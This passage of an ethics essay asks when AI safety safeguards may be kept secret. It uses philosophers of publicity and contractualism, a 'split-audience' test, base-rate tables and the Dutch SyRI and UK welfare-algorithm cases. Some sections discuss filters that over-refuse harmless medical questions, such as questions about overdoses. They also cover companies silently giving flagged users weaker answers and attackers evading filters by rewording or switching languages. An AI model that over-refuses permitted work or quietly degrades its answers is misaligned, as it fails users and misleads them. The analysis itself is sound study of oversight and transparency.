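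Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the premise. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who is the best known of them on this subject, held that an act that would be wrong if done openly can sometimes be right if done in secret. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that the choice of whether to tell people about a policy should also be judged by its results. According to *Publicity in morality*, they accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. They would probably condemn most of the secret policies that Kant condemned, but only after considering the results.

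Eggleston also argues that a publicity requirement on moral theories begs the question, because it forbids consequentialists to judge the act of spreading or hiding a moral theory by its results, which is how they judge everything else. He allows that someone could still defend publicity as a substantive moral claim within a rival theory. So whoever relies on the first premise has to argue for it, and can't treat it as part of the meaning of "morality".

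His other argument is that the requirement excludes almost every moral theory. Under nearly all of them, including common-sense morality, we should prevent a disaster when we can do so with little sacrifice. But someone might be able to prevent a disaster only by doing something that makes everybody stop accepting the theory. The theory would then require an act that ends its own acceptance, so it fails even the weakest version of the requirement. Eggleston admits that such a case is unlikely. It is also far removed from AI safeguards, since no filter works by destroying its users' moral beliefs.

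In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi (2021) tries to support something like the first premise without assuming that consequentialism is false. He first concedes that several familiar complaints about hidden moralities don't work against a determined consequentialist. If critics call the secrecy deceptive, the consequentialist can reply that deception is usually wrong but not always. If they say it is unfair to blame people for breaking rules they never heard of, the consequentialist can decline to blame them.

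Cholbi's own argument is that nobody can tell whether a burden is justified without knowing how heavy it is, and that the people who bear it are usually the best judges of that. His examples include giving birth and watching a companion die in combat, which outsiders can't fully measure by imagining them. The sufferers' judgement isn't final. Dickens's Scrooge finds ordinary moral demands excessive while ignoring what he demands of his clerk, and others can give reasons why he is wrong. But anyone who disagrees with the affected person has to start from what that person reports, and needs reasons to set it aside.

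Cholbi writes about whole moral theories, but his argument also applies to a single policy. An engineer may see a false positive as one of 500 in a million queries. A nurse knows what it is like when the assistant refuses to answer a question about an overdose while the patient is waiting. If the company hides the policy from her, it may never learn what that is like.

Cholbi considers the objection that the people in charge could ask about burdens and still keep their principles to themselves. He answers that once they have accepted other people's judgement about burdens, they have little ground for ignoring it on everything else. This answer is less convincing for a company with a real security secret, because the company can ask nurses how a refusal burdens them and still have a good reason not to tell them the threshold for refusing. Cholbi's argument therefore gives companies a strong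 reason to consult the people they burden, but it doesn't show that they must disclose every detail.

Defenders of a particular secret policy are more likely to dispute the second premise. They may claim that any outcry would come from ignorance, and that the affected people would accept the policy if they understood it. Sometimes they are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who distrust a doctrine merely because they prefer simple ones. Such distrust is weak evidence that the doctrine is unjust.

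But a company that argues this way weakens its own case for secrecy. If the small firms would approve of the switch once they understood it, the managers could explain it to them, unless the explanation would also help attackers. And if the managers expect the firms to object foolishly, they have to show that their own judgement is better. Luban made this point about politicians, arguing that although the wise may be few and leaders are few, it doesn't follow that the leaders are wise. The managers also profit from the scheme, which is another reason to doubt them.

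This conclusion rules out only one justification, and a better one may exist. Suppose a company's only defence of a very strict filter is that nurses haven't noticed how many of their questions it blocks. That defence fails as soon as the nurses find out. But if the company can show that a new model poses a serious danger and that the company needs two months to make the filter more precise, the nurses might accept the filter for those reasons.

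### Splitting the audience

When a policy fails after a company publishes it, it can be hard to tell whether attackers or affected people caused the failure, because both groups learned of the policy at the same time. A thought experiment can distinguish the two causes.

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen (1984) uses a similar device for criminal law. He imagines the public and officials such as judges in two soundproof rooms, a condition he calls acoustic separation. The public hears rules about how to behave, and judges hear rules about whom to punish. He applies this to duress, the defence that someone committed a crime under threat. The public hears only that the crime is forbidden, so people have every reason to resist the threat, while judges hear that they should spare a person who gave in. In the real world, people hear both messages, and those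 who expect to be spared may be less likely to resist.

The hidden rule in this example is more lenient than the public one. Dan-Cohen remarks that people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. A policy can therefore depend on public ignorance without giving the uninformed a reason to complain, so the definition of a secrecy-dependent justification includes harm.

To examine a safeguard, put the attackers in one room and the affected people in the other, leaving aside for the moment anyone who belongs in both. Then disclose the policy twice:

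- **Only the attackers learn it.** If they can now get around it, the policy fails by evasion.
- **Only the affected people learn it, and no attacker ever does.** If they have good grounds to reject it, the policy fails by objection.

Disclosing the first company's secret threshold would undermine it only by helping people evade it, because the biology student would have no new complaint after learning it. The second company's scheme would fail only because small firms would learn that they get a weaker model and would have good grounds to reject the arrangement. That information wouldn't help someone trying to build a weapon.

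That scheme isn't a safeguard, but safeguards can fail by objection too. The table has one for each combination of results.

| | Affected people have no good grounds to reject it | Affected people have good grounds to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers can't get around it** | *Fails neither way.* The company sends one conversation in a hundred, chosen at random, to closer automated review. | *Fails by objection.* The company removes dangerous biology from a model's training data, loses much ordinary medicine with it, and sells the model to hospitals as fully trained. |
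| **Attackers can get around it** | *Fails by evasion.* The company blocks requests that score above 0.80, under a published rule and with a published error rate. | *Fails both ways.* The company treats every request in five particular languages as suspicious and answers it with a weaker model, without telling the user. |

The random review can be public for the same reason the harbour inspector's coin toss can. The company may gain from announcing it, because a check deters only people who have heard of it. Kant stated a companion principle for such cases but did not develop it. He wrote that maxims that need publicity to succeed are in harmony with both politics and justice.

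In the hospital example, attackers who learn the secret can't get the missing biology out of the model, because the developer never put it in. The company therefore has no security reason to keep the secret. The hospitals have good reason to object, since their doctors may rely on the model for medicine it never learned. If the model were honestly labelled, they might well accept it at a lower price or for other work.

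The language filter is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because the company has a real security reason for hiding it. Attackers who saw the list would switch to English. But if innocent speakers of those five languages learned of the policy, they could object that they get worse answers because of the language they speak. The risk that attackers would evade the filter gives these users no reason to accept worse answers.

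A company may be right that a policy would fail if attackers knew about it, but that doesn't show whether users would accept the policy if they knew. A critic can make the opposite mistake by showing that users would object and assuming that the company invented its security reason. Disclosing a policy can help attackers even if users would also object to it.

The words "good grounds" matter in the second disclosure because protest and silence can both mislead. Users who hear that a program scores every message may protest because they think employees are reading their conversations. If no employee is, their protest rests on a mistake that the company can correct. A hospital that has built its records system around one model may put up with a bad policy because it can't afford to switch. Kant's test would permit that policy if one looked only at whether the plan survives. The policy still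 fails by objection in the split-audience experiment, because the hospital has good grounds to reject it whether or not it can act on them.

### Harm without secrecy, and secrecy without the excuse

A policy can harm people and still pass both parts of the experiment. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured, a service that handles ten million queries a day would refuse about 5,000 harmless ones. Each refusal wastes somebody's time, and a few may do much more harm. If the filter guards against a grave danger and the company has no less harmful way to prevent it, the people affected may have no good grounds to reject the policy, but the company still has a reason to reduce the harm to them.

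People can also reasonably accept a policy and turn out to be wrong. Suppose a company honestly publishes an estimate that a new model would make biological attacks much easier, and its users accept a strict filter for that reason. If later research shows that the model adds almost nothing to what a textbook offers, the filter did harm for little benefit. The company didn't rely on secrecy to justify the filter, and the remedy is to loosen it.

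A secret policy may also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Suppose that employees who review blocked conversations copy the medical questions and sell them to an insurer. They have to keep this secret because users would be furious if they found out. But disclosing it would not make it acceptable, because users would still lose their privacy and some might lose their insurance.

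Most of the small firms' complaint would disappear if the company had told them before they signed that heavy users get a weaker model at this price, because they could then have taken the offer or bought elsewhere. The company wronged them largely by taking their money under a false description. It could have avoided that wrong by being honest in its contract, whereas the reviewers would have to stop selling the questions to avoid theirs.

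## How much of a policy has to be public

The company could have written an honest contract with the small firms without explaining how its classifier recognises a heavy user. Anyone who asks an organisation to be open therefore has to say how much detail they want. Kant's test doesn't specify how detailed the description of a policy should be, although the same policy can pass or fail depending on that detail.

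### The generality problem

Suppose the police plan to search a gang's warehouse. They could describe what they are about to do in at least three ways:

- "We will search the warehouse on Dock Road at 5 a.m. on Tuesday." If the police announce this, the gang will have emptied the warehouse by Monday night.
- "We search premises without warning when a judge has approved it." The police can announce this, and a gang that reads it still won't know when to move its goods.
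- "We do what is necessary to keep the city safe." The police can announce this too, but it would also cover beating confessions out of the gang.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, an operation against the mafia, and concludes that the more specific the description of a policy, the more likely it is that publishing it would defeat the policy. Every surprise inspection would fail a test that required full detail, as would an army's secrecy about where it stores its weapons. But almost any policy would pass if a very general description were enough. For example, Kant's large state could not announce that it meant to annex its small neighbour, but it could announce that every state may take the steps its security requires.

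Disclosure can defeat a policy that is right, and a policy may be wrong even if its author could safely announce it in vague terms.

Even a policy that promotes openness can depend on some obscurity. Freedom-of-information laws let citizens ask for official documents. The encyclopedia suggests that they may work best if active citizens know them well and civil servants hardly think about them, because officials who expect requests may stop writing things down and settle awkward matters in conversation. Announcing this plan to civil servants would defeat it, but that alone doesn't make the plan unjust.

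In a Glomar response, an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. Suppose a man asks an intelligence agency for its file on him. If the agency told people when it had no file on them and refused to answer everyone else, each refusal would reveal that it has one. So it has to give everyone the same answer, and it can't tell him which reason for refusing applies to him. But it can publish the general rule that it will neither confirm nor deny when the answer would reveal something it may legitimately protect. The encyclopedia accepts such a rule if the public has discussed which grounds for refusal are legitimate and if procedures exist for checking the refusals.

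Its next case, taken from Luban, is an imaginary court system that really exists to keep the peace, where judges will give up a just verdict to prevent a riot. People accept the verdicts because they believe the courts aim at justice, so announcing the real aim would put the peace at risk. But the government could safely publish a more general rule that an institution may let people believe it pursues one legitimate goal when it pursues another, if that works better. Nobody would disobey a court after reading this rule, because it doesn't mention courts.

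The agency and the hidden-aim courts look alike only if they are described so generally that both are just officials who don't explain everything. The man who asked for his file knows that he has no answer, but a litigant in the courts thinks she is getting justice and doesn't know that she may be getting something else. Mahon notes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong.

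### What Luban's repair leaves open

Luban's repair asks whether the opposition that would defeat a policy rests at least partly on morally justified grounds. This test works well for policies that someone has described in detail. Litigants who learned that judges decide cases to keep the peace would have a good reason to stop deferring to them. Some would also stop for bad reasons, such as wanting to escape a debt. The word "partly" matters because a policy doesn't become just when some of its opponents have bad motives.

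A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it holds records, can protect a legitimate investigation or hide an abuse. A suspect who learned of his file might flee the country, but a journalist who learned that an agency was watching her because of her reporting would have good grounds to challenge the surveillance in court. The agency gives both of them the same reply, so we can apply Luban's repair only by looking at what the agency is doing to each.

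The repair applies only to policies that would fail if announced. A policy announced as "We do what is necessary to keep the city safe" would not fail, so the repair does not apply to it. The repair does not settle how specific the announcement must be, but several writers have proposed ways to decide this.

### Secrets about secrets

In *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, the philosopher Michael Skerker (2018) describes how Luban distinguishes a secret from the fact that somebody is keeping it. The identity of an undercover officer is a first-order secret. If the police also hid the fact that they use undercover officers, that would be a second-order secret, a secret about secrets. Luban thinks the police may hide an officer's identity because they can reveal that they use undercover officers without exposing anyone. A third-order secret would be a policy of keeping all police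 activities secret. Luban thinks the government must not adopt such a policy, because it would give officials unchecked power.

The political scientist Dennis Thompson argues that citizens can't evaluate some policies without defeating them (quoted in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen 2009). His answer to this dilemma is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". *Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska 2018) explains that this involves officials admitting that they are keeping secrets in some area, giving their reasons in terms of general policies, and disclosing the process by which they adopt and pursue the secret policies.

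In an earlier book with Amy Gutmann, Thompson also asked that citizens have a chance to decide in advance whether a policy is justified and to review its details afterwards. Under that standard, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval to have them, though it could keep any particular prison secret.

This works only if officials give honest and specific reasons. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar (2007) doubts that we can rely on them to do so. Giving a reason may reveal something, and only the officials can estimate how much. They may refuse to give one, or give one so general that nobody can test it. Sagar compares leaving such calculations to officials with asking a suspect to supply the evidence. He reports that over half a century US officials refused repeated requests for even the most general information about intelligence budgets. William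 Colby, a former director of the CIA, had argued that publishing a single total would start a debate about why it had changed, and that the debate would soon reach the details.

An AI company, like an intelligence agency, knows best how much disclosing a given reason would help attackers. But the company's users can see some of a safeguard's effects for themselves. If the company marks each refusal and publishes how often it refuses requests, users can compare their own experience with the published rate. People outside an intelligence agency can't check its budget in this way.

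Thompson conceded another weakness, which Mokrosinska takes up. People who judge a secret programme only as a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. Voters might approve of extra airport searches and never learn that officers mostly search members of one minority.

Mokrosinska thinks secret policies can have democratic authority without Thompson's publicity, because citizens authorise the procedures and limits under which officials decide. A decision can therefore bind citizens even if they don't know its content. She still wants officials to be accountable, through committees that see the information while it is sensitive and through disclosure once it no longer is. Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, likewise wants someone outside an authority to check what it conceals. Mokrosinska's argument about authority offers little support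 to AI companies, because their users didn't elect them and have no vote on their procedures.

### What an adversary could do with each fact

Skerker considers what an adversary could do with disclosed information in eight kinds of intelligence and military work, from codebreaking to troop movements. He finds that many operations can still work if they are disclosed only in general terms. A government can reveal that it breaks into foreign computer networks, and even name an agency it targets, because every technologically advanced state already assumes this and defends itself. But it shouldn't reveal that its agents will pose as defence contractors this July.

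He ends up with five recurring arguments for or against secrecy. Each has a counterpart in AI safeguards:

| Skerker's argument | Intelligence or military example | A similar case in an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence:** the adversary already expects this and takes precautions | An agency can say that it recruits spies abroad | A company can say that it filters questions about pathogens |
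| **Avoidance:** the adversary would stop doing what gives it away | An agency hides its ability to intercept a certain kind of call | A company hides which account behaviour makes it suspect an attack |
| **Randomness:** the adversary may gamble on escaping notice | An agency has less need for secrecy if it catches only some calls | A company can say that it reviews one conversation in a hundred |
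| **Danger:** disclosure would put people at risk | An agency hides the name of a spy | A company hides a way past its filter that it hasn't yet repaired |
| **Asymmetry:** the adversary is too weak to use the information | An air force can reveal plans to use stealth bombers against a country that can't detect them | A company can publish how it combines two scores if attackers can't obtain either |

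Skerker disagrees with Luban about cases of avoidance, because sometimes a programme's very existence has to stay secret. In 1998 the media revealed that US agencies could monitor al-Qaeda's satellite phone calls, and the group allegedly stopped making them, though Skerker notes that journalists dispute whether the leak caused the change. He would let a state facing a serious threat hide such programmes entirely, arguing that everyone affected could agree to this in advance.

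He admits that the public then has no way of knowing whether a hidden programme is vital and well run or corrupt. Legislators on an oversight committee could find out, but if they have sworn secrecy and the agency ignores their concerns, they have no legal way to alert the public.

Skerker is more helpful on what ordinary people need to know. Most can't tell whether stopping and searching random young men is the most efficient way to reduce gang violence, but they can see that it disrupts neighbourhood life and offends innocent people, which is enough reason to ask the police for an explanation. To assess the explanation, they also need to know how serious the danger is.

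### Asking people beforehand

The philosopher Sissela Bok held that a democracy can justify only those deceptive practices that people could openly debate and consent to in advance. Unmarked police cars pass this test because drivers can argue about them and vote for politicians who would ban them. Drivers still won't know whether the car behind them is one, but anyone who speeds takes a known risk. According to Chinen, Bok thought secrecy useful to society for three purposes: surprise, confidentiality, and letting officials deliberate before they go public.

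Public debate can justify only the parts of a policy that people had a chance to discuss. If a police chief secretly sent nearly all the unmarked cars to poor districts, drivers' consent to unmarked cars in general would not justify that decision.

It is less clear who decides what people could consent to. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* summarises a version of Bok's approach for counsellors, who should look for a truthful alternative, weigh the moral arguments for and against the lie, and then ask how the public would react if it knew. But the counsellor who is tempted to lie is also the one imagining that reaction. Thompson may face the same problem, because *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* suggests that when he defends secrecy as necessary, he implicitly relies on what citizens would agree to if given the chance.

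An actual public debate is better evidence of what people would accept than an imagined one, but it takes time. A legislature can spend a year debating unmarked police cars, while an AI company may change a safeguard several times in that period. The company's users usually consent only by accepting terms they haven't read. A company could still ask the public, or a sample of its users, about a type of measure before it needs one. For instance, it could ask whether they would accept a weaker model's answers to some biology questions if it always told them about the switch, though their answer would not apply to switches it didn't disclose.

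### Honesty about when one would deceive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human rationality, proposes a rule for individuals in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He thinks even extremely honest people would lie if the Gestapo asked whether they were hiding Jews in the attic. Since he would lie too, he can't promise never to say anything false. His rule is that people should not lie where an unusually honest person wouldn't, and should answer truthfully when someone asks in what circumstances they would lie.

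The rule also forbids the person asking from using such questions to extract particular facts. Otherwise, a Gestapo officer could ask, "Are you the sort of person who would lie about hiding Jews?" Yudkowsky wants both loyal citizens and resistance fighters to avoid answering that question, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

He uses the same reasoning to show where Glomar responses stop working. A navy can always refuse to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, because the subject is narrow and people understand the policy. But nobody can refuse every question about what they did last night, and someone who refuses only after hiding a fugitive gives the secret away.

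An AI company could copy the navy on one narrow question: whether it is reviewing a particular account. It would have to give everyone the same reply and say publicly that it reviews some accounts. This silence would be much harder to defend if the company were also giving the user worse answers, because the user would then be relying on a false belief about the service. A customer who pays for the stronger model and unknowingly gets the weaker one is more like the litigant in the hidden-aim courts than like the man who asked for his file.

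Under meta-honesty, a company would publish the circumstances in which it would mislead people and be willing to defend each one. Yudkowsky stresses that someone who admits in advance to telling a certain kind of lie still needs a good reason for telling it. The company that switched small firms could not excuse itself by announcing that it sometimes misleads customers about which model they are using.

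Yudkowsky worried that his rule was too subtle for most people to follow. A reply, *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), raises the more serious problem that people can deceive without lying. In its example, from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a government institute wants to discredit a new metal. The institute writes that a crack "may" appear after heavy use and that nobody can entirely rule out an unknown reaction. In the reply's version of the story, the metal has passed every available test. Each statement is literally true, but the public concludes that the metal is dangerous.

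Companies can describe their safeguards in statements that are true but too vague to be informative. "Answers may vary" is true of every language model, so users who read it can't tell whether the developer has deliberately made the model worse for certain customers. A company could truthfully say that it never lies and still leave its users with no idea what it is doing to them.

### One safeguard at three levels of detail

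These proposals can guide the wording of an actual policy. Take the invented company with the filter against biological weapons, and suppose that it now passes flagged questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them. It could describe this policy in general terms:

> We take steps to keep our services safe and reliable. These may affect the answers you receive.

It could say more:

> A program checks biology questions and answers for help with making, strengthening or spreading dangerous pathogens. If it finds a likely match, a weaker model answers and you see a notice. We do this because in our tests the stronger model gave beginners useful help with several steps of this work. Last month we sent 1 in 400 biology questions to the weaker model. Specialists checked a random sample of these and found that nine in ten were harmless. You can report a mistake from the notice, and a person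 will reply within two working days. We keep the program's exact settings and any unfixed weaknesses secret because people could use them to get past it.

Or it could publish everything. This version would add that the program switches models at a score of 0.80. It would also describe a disguise that got a dangerous request past the program last week, and say that engineers expect to have fixed the problem in two weeks.

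| | General version | Middle version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What may the company do to me?** | Something that "may affect" answers | Give me a weaker model's answer, with a notice | As in the middle version |
| **Why?** | Safety or reliability | To prevent help with pathogens, which its tests showed to be a real risk | As in the middle version |
| **How often?** | Not stated | 1 in 400 biology questions, mostly by mistake | As in the middle version |
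| **What can I do about it?** | Not stated | Report it and get a reply from a person | As in the middle version |
| **What can an attacker use?** | Nothing | Very little | The threshold and a working attack |

The general version fails because it would fit almost any policy. The company that moved small firms to a weaker model to save money could publish the same wording and say it was keeping the service reliable.

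The middle version gives people something to judge. At a rate of 1 in 400, a student who asks 200 biology questions a term can work out that she has about a 39% chance of at least one switch. She may find that tolerable. A nurse may object that nine mistakes in every ten switches are too many, without knowing how to build a better classifier. An attacker learns that the company guards against questions about pathogens, which he would have assumed anyway. He also learns that the program sometimes switches models, but he would have learned that from the notice the first time it happened.

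The full version adds a number that means little to the student, because she can't see how her own questions score. The successful attack matters more to her, because if people can easily get past the filter, she is putting up with mistaken switches for very little protection. But she only needs to know how well the filter works, and the company can tell her this without describing the attack. For example, it could add to the middle version that outside testers needed forty hours to get past the filter. Once engineers have fixed the weakness, the company can usually publish the attack too, which would give users the later review that Gutmann and Thompson asked for.

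The middle version still has the flaw that Thompson conceded, because an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose 2% of the biology questions concern drug overdoses, and these account for half of all the switches. The overall rate is still 1 in 400, but the company switches 1 in 16 questions about overdoses and only about 1 in 780 of the others. A nurse who reads the average would seriously underestimate how often her questions about overdoses will be switched. The company should therefore publish separate rates wherever they differ this much. In this case the breakdown would hardly help an attacker, who can ask a few questions about poisons and find out that they attract attention.

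For some policies, no level of published detail can inform the people affected without also helping attackers. The company that secretly gives weaker answers to requests in five particular languages could publish how often it does this in each language. Speakers of those languages would then see that it treats them worse than others, but attackers would see which languages to avoid. If it published only an overall rate, attackers wouldn't learn which languages are on the list, but speakers wouldn't learn about the unequal treatment either. Better wording can't solve this problem because both groups need the same fact. The company would have to change the filter, or find someone who can see the list and judge it on the speakers' behalf.

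## Whose objection counts

If the company with the language filter revealed its list, speakers of the five languages would object, and so would an attacker who had been writing in one of them. Nearly every safeguard would be opposed by someone who learned how it works, because it is meant to stop people from doing things they want to do. An objection therefore proves nothing until we know what the person is complaining about and what others would have to put up with if the company gave way.

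### What people could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, on this comparison. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). The word "informed" rules out consent that people give only because someone has withheld information from them.

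To use the test, we imagine how a principle would affect people in each position and compare their burdens. A person burdened by the principle can't reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily.

A principle that allows a company to refuse to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen burdens the attacker, who has to give up a project he cares about. But he can't reasonably reject it, because any principle that let him continue would expose other people to a risk of death. A nurse whose question about overdoses is also blocked by the company's filter has a stronger objection if the company could let such questions through without making attacks much easier, because that alternative would burden others little.

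Under this test, whether an objection counts depends on what it is about, not on who makes it. An attacker's objection to being stopped does not count. But if employees also sold his medical questions to an insurer, he would be objecting to being wronged, and that objection would count as much as anyone else's.

People can also object to the way a policy picks them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. Somebody has to bear them either way, but the victims of the first principle can also object that it disrespects them. Speakers of the five languages could make a similar objection. The company might reply that attackers favour those languages, but it would then have to show this and explain why it can't judge requests by their content instead.

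Scanlon's original theory did not let people add up their complaints. A thousand users who each lost a minute could not outweigh one person who lost her life. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now thinks this ban went too far, partly because it made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers rather than one. In his revised view, anyone who wants to reject a principle must consider the reasons of everyone who would suffer without it, but the objection must still belong to a single person. A nurse who opposes a filter must therefore consider every life it protects. Other users' delays can cancel out opposing reasons of similar weight, but she can't add them up into one large complaint of her own.

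Some critics suspect that the word "reasonably" already contains the moral answer. Scanlon replies that it only means having sufficient reason once other people's reasons are taken into account. He concedes that such judgements are often unclear, and that deciding which interests are relevant is broadly a moral question. A company therefore can't calculate an answer from the test, but can use it to identify which burdens to compare.

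### One person as suspect, customer and competitor

The split-audience experiment excluded anyone who was both an attacker and an affected person, but a company often can't tell which of the two a customer is.

An engineer at a small AI firm might pay for a larger company's assistant and send it thousands of questions to compare its answers with her own model's. The larger company might suspect her of copying the answers to train a rival product, which its terms forbid. Because she is a suspect and a competitor as well as a customer, any objection from her may sound self-serving.

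As a suspect, she may dislike having the company check her account. Skerker would ask which security measures everyone affected could agree to, knowing that officials might use those measures on them. Most of us could accept a proportionate check on these terms, especially if it gave us a chance to clear our names. As a competitor, she may resent losing a useful tool, but a company has no general moral duty to help its rivals and could openly refuse to serve them.

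Her complaint as a customer is much stronger. She pays for the answers and relies on them, so if the company secretly makes them worse, she will draw false conclusions about how good her own model is. AI researchers made complaints like this in June 2026 about a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

A customer who breaks the terms by copying answers has arguably lost her claim to good ones, and the company could certainly close her account. But the company doesn't know that the customer it suspects is copying. Scanlon's test applies to principles, and the company can't follow the principle "mislead the guilty", because its classifier only identifies suspects. In practice it would follow the principle "mislead anyone the classifier flags", and innocent people can object to that.

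### Most flagged requests are innocent

An example with invented figures shows how many innocent people this principle can affect. A company receives 10 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about twice the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's classifiers.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
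|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 |
| **Not flagged** | 50 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,051 |
| **All requests** | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

About 91% of the flagged requests (9,999 of 10,949) are innocent. The filter wrongly flags only one innocent request in a thousand, but the share is this high because there are 9,999 innocent requests for every malicious one.

Catching more attacks would hardly change the innocent share, which would still be about 91% if the filter caught all 1,000 malicious requests. If the company cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the filter would wrongly flag about 1,000 requests, and the innocent share would fall to 51%.

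The filter may be justified even though 91% of its flags are wrong. One of the 950 attacks it caught might have killed thousands of people, while a refusal delays most users by a few minutes. Skerker requires a security measure to work more often than not. The filter meets that standard if one counts the share of attacks it catches (95%), but not if one counts the share of its flags that are right (9%). The rate of wrong flags matters most when the company decides what to do after a flag. If it chooses a response that would be fair only to attackers, it will act unfairly in more than nine in ten flagged cases.

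### Visible refusal and hidden treatment

Suppose each of the 9,999 innocent requests comes from a different user. If the company refuses the requests openly, these users can reword the question, appeal, ask a colleague or try another company's model. If one in twenty users appeals, the company receives about 500 appeals and may notice that many concern drug overdoses.

If the company secretly gives these users weaker answers instead, they have no reason to do any of this. A nurse may act on the weaker answer. The company receives no appeals, and it may take the silence as a sign that the filter harms nobody.

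Hidden treatment also affects the users whom the filter leaves alone. Scanlon argues that people have reason to want both freedom from intrusion and justified confidence that others won't intrude, which is part of why privacy matters. When a company always announces its refusals, a user who sees no notice knows that she has received the normal answer. Once users learn that the company secretly weakens some answers, the senders of the other 9,989,001 innocent requests can't tell whether their answers were weakened.

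If refusals are visible, some senders of the 950 malicious requests will reword them and get through. Contractualists have debated a case with a similar trade-off, in which city officials have to remove hazardous waste. They can warn residents to stay indoors, or they can remove the waste secretly. A warning will make some people curious enough to come and look, so more people will suffer lung damage than if the removal were secret. But everyone injured after a warning will have had a chance to stay away, unlike the victims of a secret removal.

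According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists favour the warning, partly because people don't want officials to be free to hide important information on the grounds that the public can't handle it. Critics reply that contractualism has trouble justifying the warning, since it makes a person who can't resist danger worse off. Contractualists answer that a principle has to suit what people in general have reason to want, and that most people want some control over the risks they face.

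The example gives only limited support for visible refusals. The extra injuries in the city happen to people who ignored a warning, but if a refusal notice helps an attacker release a pathogen, the victims never had a choice. A company that guards against a catastrophe therefore has to ask how much protection the hidden treatment adds. Skerker would have the company first identify the measures that work best and then choose the one that most respects people's rights. If open refusals and account closures stop attackers about as well as secretly weakened answers, the company should refuse openly.

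So far the example has treated all innocent users alike, but a filter's mistakes may fall mostly on one group. Most of us accept a small risk of dying in a road accident because we all gain so much from motor vehicles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path. He gains nothing from air travel but could be killed by debris from a plane, so he has a complaint before anything has happened to him. A group that bears most of a filter's mistakes can likewise complain in advance about bearing them for the sake of everyone else's safety. But it has to know that its error rate is higher, and governments that look for benefit fraud have been reluctant to publish the information that would show this.

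### The Dutch fraud-detection system

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It linked files from several public bodies, which could include 17 categories of personal data, and gave points for each risk indicator. Lawmakers had given a few examples of possible indicators, such as a bank balance that grows very quickly within a year. When someone's score passed a cut-off, analysts reviewed the case and could file a risk report.

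The government kept SyRI's actual indicators and model secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. When civil rights groups sued, it did not give them to the judges either. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check the government's claim that SyRI was only a simple decision tree. Officials also had no duty to tell people about a risk report about them, which could stay on a register for two years. People could ask to see the register, but few would have had a reason to.

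The court declared the claims of two writers who had joined the case as individuals inadmissible because they couldn't point to facts suggesting that SyRI had processed their data. The law didn't require officials to notify people whose data they had used, so such facts would have been hard to find. The case went ahead because the court ruled the claims of several organisations admissible.

The court accepted that the government had a good reason to look for fraud. It cited undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. But it ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside could verify how the system chose people and the law didn't provide enough other safeguards to make up for this.

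The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The judges couldn't tell whether the government had dealt with that risk, and they did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded that the secrecy had made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge the decision to investigate them. It also said that The Hague District Court was not persuaded that officials had to hide how the model worked. But the court refused to order the government to disclose the model. It objected to keeping the model secret without an adequate check, and left open the possibility that further legal safeguards could compensate for the secrecy.

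### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. An advance helps people pay their bills until their first regular payment arrives. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to pay the requests that the model marks as high risk. To avoid prejudicing the decision, the department doesn't tell the employee that a model picked the case, and this secrecy protects the claimant.

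The department was less willing to tell the public how the model treated different groups. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department tried in court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024, released through a freedom-of-information request, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department promised to publish its analysis of bias after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

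The Department for Work and Pensions published the results in July 2025 in *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department counted a referral as correct if the employee then refused the payment, so its figures don't show the employees' own mistakes. In the table, 1 means a group fared the same as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
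|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
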